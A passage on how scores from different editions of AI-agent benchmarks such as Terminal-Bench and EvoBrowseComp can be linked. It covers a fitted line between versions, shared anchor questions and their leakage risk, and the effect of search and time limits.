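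A single agent isn't enough, because an edition may suit some agents better than others. The Terminal-Bench results give an idea of how accurate such a link can be. Buchanan and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of their 19 agents:

score on version 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on version 2.0

An agent that scored 60% on the old version should therefore score about 64.5% on the new one. But Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than seven points above the line, and the two weakest agents scored lower on the new version, although the line predicts a gain. The line describes the overall trend well, but it can't reliably rank two agents with similar scores. The two versions also shared 61 unchanged tasks, so scores on two editions with entirely different questions would probably match less closely.

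Another option is to include some of the same questions in both editions. If an agent's score on the shared questions stays the same while its score on the rest falls, the new questions are probably harder for it. However, shared questions can expire or leak. Newer models may also have learned the answers in training, which would make the new questions look harder than they are. Keeping the shared questions private reduces the risk of leaks, but they would still need regular checks.

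Changing a benchmark's search or time limits can affect scores more than new questions do. EvoBrowseComp allows 40 searches and page visits per question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% on the English questions at its "high" reasoning setting but 16.5% at its maximum setting, where it exceeded the limit on three-quarters of them. On Terminal-Bench, the choice of agent software changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 20 points under the normal time limit, and allowing more time removed most of the gap. Two editions with equally hard questions would still give different scores if one allowed more searches or time.
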